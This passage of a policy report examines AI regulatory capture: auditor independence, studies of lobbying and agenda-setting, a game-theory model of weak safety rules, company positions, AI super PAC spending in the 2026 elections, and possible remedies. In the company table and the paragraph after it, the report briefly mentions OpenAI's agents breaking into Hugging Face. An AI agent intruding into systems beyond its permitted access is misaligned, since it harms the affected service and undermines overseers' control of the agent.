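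There is still no common standard for audits. The accord does not set one or require companies to publish audit findings, and California's agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors.

American practice on auditor independence resembles Gujarat's before the trial. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody is assigned to repeat the auditor's tests. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has an incentive to report what the client wants to hear.

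The United States also has no regulator that could act on a bad audit the way the nuclear regulator did at Peach Bottom. California's fines are small, and no rule connects an auditor's findings to the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

The lack of independence would be the cheapest of these gaps to close. The accord's six signatories could pay fixed fees into a common fund, let a public body such as NIST choose each company's auditor from a qualified list, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. At $1 million per company, moderate audits would cost about $6 million a year, plus the repeat tests. This would not require a new law, but each company would have to give up the right to choose its auditor.

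## Lobbying, campaign money and the evidence for regulatory capture

Legislators will decide whether AI developers can keep choosing their own auditors. AI companies lobby those legislators, and the companies' executives and investors help fund election campaigns. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to regulatory capture. Those are reasons to expect capture, but they don't establish that it has happened. Companies have clearly tried to influence AI law, but there is much less evidence that they have turned a law against the public interest, which capture also requires.

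### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They gave the interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important, a view that looks dated after the 2026 elections.

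Agenda-setting means steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. The interviewees' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023, which some feared would determine what later regulation looked like. That was a good prediction, since the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both build on company frameworks. But this influence alone does not establish capture, because the frameworks may have been a sensible place to start.

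Interviews are a good way to learn how influence works in private. Interviewees described dinners with officials, for example, and trade associations that oppose rules on behalf of their largest members. But interviews are a poor measure of how often these efforts succeed. The table probably prompted some of the answers, and Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience. The figure of 15 out of 17 reflects what worried well-informed people in early 2024, before most of the laws and campaign groups existed.

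In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to funding research and playing down risks, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection they had built themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences, finding 249 instances of the mechanisms.

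Each of the 249 instances is a reported tactic, counted whether or not it changed any policy, so the total is not a count of captured policies. Many involve companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in self-serving ways. This may be serious misconduct, but ignoring copyright law, for example, is different from capturing the legislators who wrote it.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The labels were hard to apply, too. At first the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture, although they also want the public to treat it as an emergency. Their study is more useful as a guide to the arguments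 that accompany these tactics. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

### Safety techniques as arguments against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a less obvious kind of influence, in which a technique that protects people can also help a company avoid a law or shape the next one. End-to-end encryption, for instance, keeps users' messages private, but it also prevents the company from reading them, which spares it from answering demands for them from regulators and the police. During consultations on the AI Act, Google asked the EU to prioritise privacy-enhancing techniques, and noted that this would make it difficult to give officials direct access to datasets.

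Safety tests can serve a similar purpose. In 2023 OpenAI called methods of evaluating risk "nascent" and suggested that governments help develop them. In 2024 Amodei cited the "nascency" of the same science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such statements direct attention to voluntary commitments and make the companies the authorities on what counts as safe.

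Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Amodei also had a point, because a statute that prescribed the tests of 2024 would be badly out of date by now. It would be more suspicious if a company called its tests reliable enough to justify releasing a model but too immature to use in law. Yew and Judge base their argument on what companies have said and what they stood to gain, which cannot show whether any legislator changed course. The EU and California have since written company evaluations into law despite the argument that they were too immature.

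### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A weak safety law sounds better than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how it can be worse. Their model has a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
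2. The developer invests in the system's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees what the developer has done and then adds its own investment or stays out.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

An example with invented numbers, which ignores performance, illustrates the cause of the problem. In the example, each unit of safety in the final product earns one unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

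Without regulation, a company that adds an amount *x* of safety gains 0.5*x* in revenue and pays *x*², so it profits most by adding 0.25. If both companies do this, the product has a safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

If the law requires the specialist to bring the final product's safety up to 0.4, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens. If the developer adds nothing, it still receives half of 0.4, or 0.2, and pays no costs. This is better than its previous 0.1875, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist has to add the whole 0.4 and still makes a profit of 0.04.

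A minimum of 0.3 would have no effect here, since the developer would get only 0.15 by adding nothing. A minimum does harm when it is high enough for the developer to exploit but lower than the safety level the companies would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that a range of such minimums exists for a broad class of cases with costs of this general kind. They also find that a minimum for the developer alone never backfires in this way.

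Regulating both companies properly can leave both better off. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product to reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Each earns 0.5 and pays 0.25, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, while the product becomes twice as safe. Neither company would have done this without the regulation, because each would have expected the other to take advantage of its effort. A company that lobbies for a strict rule may therefore simply want its business partners to do their share.

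The model treats safety as a single number that customers pay for, but some of the worst risks from AI fall on people who never bought it. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. Nobody has tested the prediction on a real AI law.

Still, it identifies a kind of lobbying to watch for. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, or to move duties from developers to the businesses that deploy their systems. A weak rule of this sort could leave the public worse off than no rule, which Moss and Carpenter would call strong capture. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid this particular problem by placing duties on developers, though neither sets a minimum level of safety.

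### What the companies want

The leading developers do not all want the same laws:

| Company | Has supported | Has opposed or criticised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules in place of state ones; yearly audits in Illinois; stronger monitoring duties in California after its agents' break-ins | SB 53, before it passed |
| Anthropic | SB 53; yearly audits in Illinois; compulsory outside tests and a government power to block releases | Federal override of state laws without adequate federal safeguards |
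| Google | One national standard, under an industry-funded regulator supervised by a federal agency | Parts of the EU's code of practice, which it signed anyway |
| Meta | The White House accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted | The EU's code, which it refused to sign |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. By August 2026 it was asking California for more regulation, but its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so it had an obvious reason to appear responsible.

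The industry is also divided over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have released such models and have commercial reasons to want them to spread, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a duty to monitor users or withdraw dangerous models would be hardest on these companies. They therefore share an interest in exemptions for open models.

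An exemption can also serve the public, because open models let small firms compete and allow researchers to study a system without permission. But it is hard to decide how broad the exemption should be. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by defining its open-source exemption broadly. Others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Open-weight companies don't agree on everything, either. Microsoft, unlike Meta, signed the EU's code, and in 2023 it proposed licences for the most capable models.

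These disagreements make it harder for the industry as a whole to capture a regulator, because a company that dislikes a proposal can tell officials what is wrong with it. This protection is weaker where the companies agree. Most would prefer one national standard to fifty state ones and disagree mainly about how strict it should be. Public positions can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

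### How much they spend on lobbying

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI that year were with industry.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta spent about $26 million. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and privacy, so it overstates what the company spent lobbying on AI. The totals also omit much of what companies do to influence policy, such as funding research and advertising. Elections have become a larger expense than lobbying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a single campaign network, more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

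### The rival campaign networks

The Brockmans fund Leading the Future, a network made up mainly of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign-finance tracker, puts the network's reported fundraising at $80.8 million by early December 2026, and its election spending at $37.6 million in 50 races. OpenAI supported yearly audits in Illinois while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign against state laws of that kind.

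Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026) reports that the nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for other work can free up funds for them.

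Neither network's finances are fully public, because each has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. By July, Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million on elections but reported raising only $9.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The rest may have come from the nonprofit.

By late June, groups that favoured stronger regulation had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million for groups such as Leading the Future, according to a count by Transformer cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). AI money in the 2026 elections thus went to both sides of the debate over regulation, although most of it came from people with a financial stake in the result.

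### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and former computer engineer who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary, held on 23 June, mattered more than the general election.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI regulation spent about $19 million to support him, most of it from Public First. He lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won with 39% of the vote. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* calls this one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

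It is hard to credit the network with the result, though. Bores, who co-wrote a law the industry disliked, had more than twice as much AI money on his side as against him. Lasher was already the favourite and had the support of a $10 million campaign backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. More importantly, Lasher also supported regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. He told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

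The campaign may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the groups wanted to send a message to candidates who were considering a position on it. Newsday (2026) reported Bores's warning that the spending would deter other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg he thought Leading the Future wanted politicians to learn that they would become targets if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its help.

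If the deterrent worked, its main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills, which leaves no record. A researcher could compare legislators in similar districts before and after June 2026 to see whether those facing a difficult primary became less likely to sponsor AI bills. Until somebody does this, the Bores race is good evidence that Leading the Future tried to punish a legislator for regulating AI, but weak evidence that the group changed any law. New York weakened the RAISE Act under industry pressure before the primary, and that is a better candidate for capture than anything that happened in the race.

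### What the money achieved by November

After June the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The competitive race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

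*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the whole campaign. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

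*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This count combines the two industries, and cryptocurrency groups provided much of the $250 million, so it does not measure the AI groups' performance alone.

The networks had far better records in the primaries, but they mostly backed incumbents and candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported won their primaries, with two still to be held.

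Such donations may still bring influence when the candidate would have won without them. A member of Congress who received one may be more willing to meet the donor's lobbyists, and may join a committee that writes AI law. Election results can't show this kind of influence. Better evidence would come from comparing the 2027 votes of members who received AI money with those of similar members who did not, especially if Congress considers overriding state laws.

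### The charge against Anthropic

Some of the industry's critics think that the campaign for AI safety is itself an attempt at capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that people were using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

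In Stigler's account of regulatory capture, firms use rules to keep out competitors, and Anthropic could plausibly have that motive. A law requiring everyone to run the tests Anthropic already runs could cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so it could gain customers if the law discouraged open ones.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for exempting smaller companies from SB 53. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. SB 53's revenue threshold does exempt a typical start-up from the law's main duties, but not Anthropic or its largest competitors. The law also does not prohibit open models.

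Anthropic's earlier lobbying also fits the charge poorly. In 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom later vetoed, and gave only cautious support to the amended version. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would have had less reason to ask for a weaker bill. Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 could instead support the opposite accusation, that it used its influence to loosen regulation.

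The cost of training a frontier model is already a much greater barrier to entry than regulatory paperwork. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the theory of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars. The economist's point is mostly right for SB 53, which requires little more than documents and reports. It would be less true of a licence that took two years to obtain, or of a duty to keep control of every copy of a model, which would exclude developers of open models no matter how much money they had.

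Those who allege regulatory capture have interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor, and LeCun's employer published open models. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of such accusations when they came from companies and investors who stood to gain from them. People with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and so can Anthropic when it warns about dangerous models.

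The charge does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Anthropic has certainly tried to influence legislation, and its critics have identified a possible motive, but they have not pointed to an AI law that moved away from the public interest and towards Anthropic's. The charge will become more serious if Congress adopts the compulsory outside tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026. A legislator could then ask how much the tests would cost a new company, whether an open developer could pass them, and whether Anthropic had helped to write them.

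### What companies tell regulators in public

Companies could also capture a regulator by overwhelming it with technical information that nobody else can check. When a federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments from the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 such consultations about AI, run by ten agencies. The study used a language model to extract each source the comments cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

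Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

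Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. Just over half of the commenters the researchers checked did so at least once, but 38 of them, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of these citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture AI regulators through public comments alone.

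This usefully corrects the picture of officials overwhelmed by corporate science, but citations are not the same as influence. A company can tell an agency more with one paragraph about a problem in its own model, citing nothing, than a university does with fifty references. The study does not trace the comments to the final rules, and it covers only consultations that led to some government response. Earlier research on other federal rules, which Tran and colleagues review, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence.

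Companies may also cite little evidence in public because they have better ways to reach officials. A university that wants to comment on a draft usually has to do so in writing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, by contrast, saw the government's 2026 testing framework before it was finished.

### Remedies with some record of success

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter ethics and disclosure rules, and better access for groups outside industry. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce capture in AI, so evidence of what works has to come from other industries.

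The best evidence is the trial in Gujarat, where auditors reported much more truthfully after factories stopped choosing and paying them. The trial studied auditors, not legislators, but AI companies influence the experts officials rely on in much the same way. A university laboratory that needs a company's money or computing power may hesitate to criticise that company. A common fund whose managers choose projects without consulting donors would reduce that pressure.

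Another remedy is to pay someone to argue for the public. Many American states have an official consumer advocate who takes part when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The advocate can hire experts and challenge the company's figures, which a household could not afford to do. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such advocates tended to allow electricity companies lower returns. These states may already have been tougher on the companies, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference.

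An AI advocate would have been useful in the separate workshops that the European Commission held with developers on its code of practice. The advocate would need enough money to hire people who understand frontier models, and a rule against working for a developer soon after leaving the job.

Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for contact between governments and AI companies, using the campaign against the tobacco industry as a model. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Its guidelines tell officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary and to make those meetings public. Governments have applied these rules unevenly, but campaigners can cite them as a clear standard when a minister meets a tobacco company in private.

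The tobacco rule's limits on contact with industry would not suit AI. A health ministry can know that smoking kills without help from cigarette companies, but an official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask its developer. The rule's disclosure requirement would be easy to copy. Agencies could publish a list of their meetings with AI companies, the drafts the companies saw and the changes they requested, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
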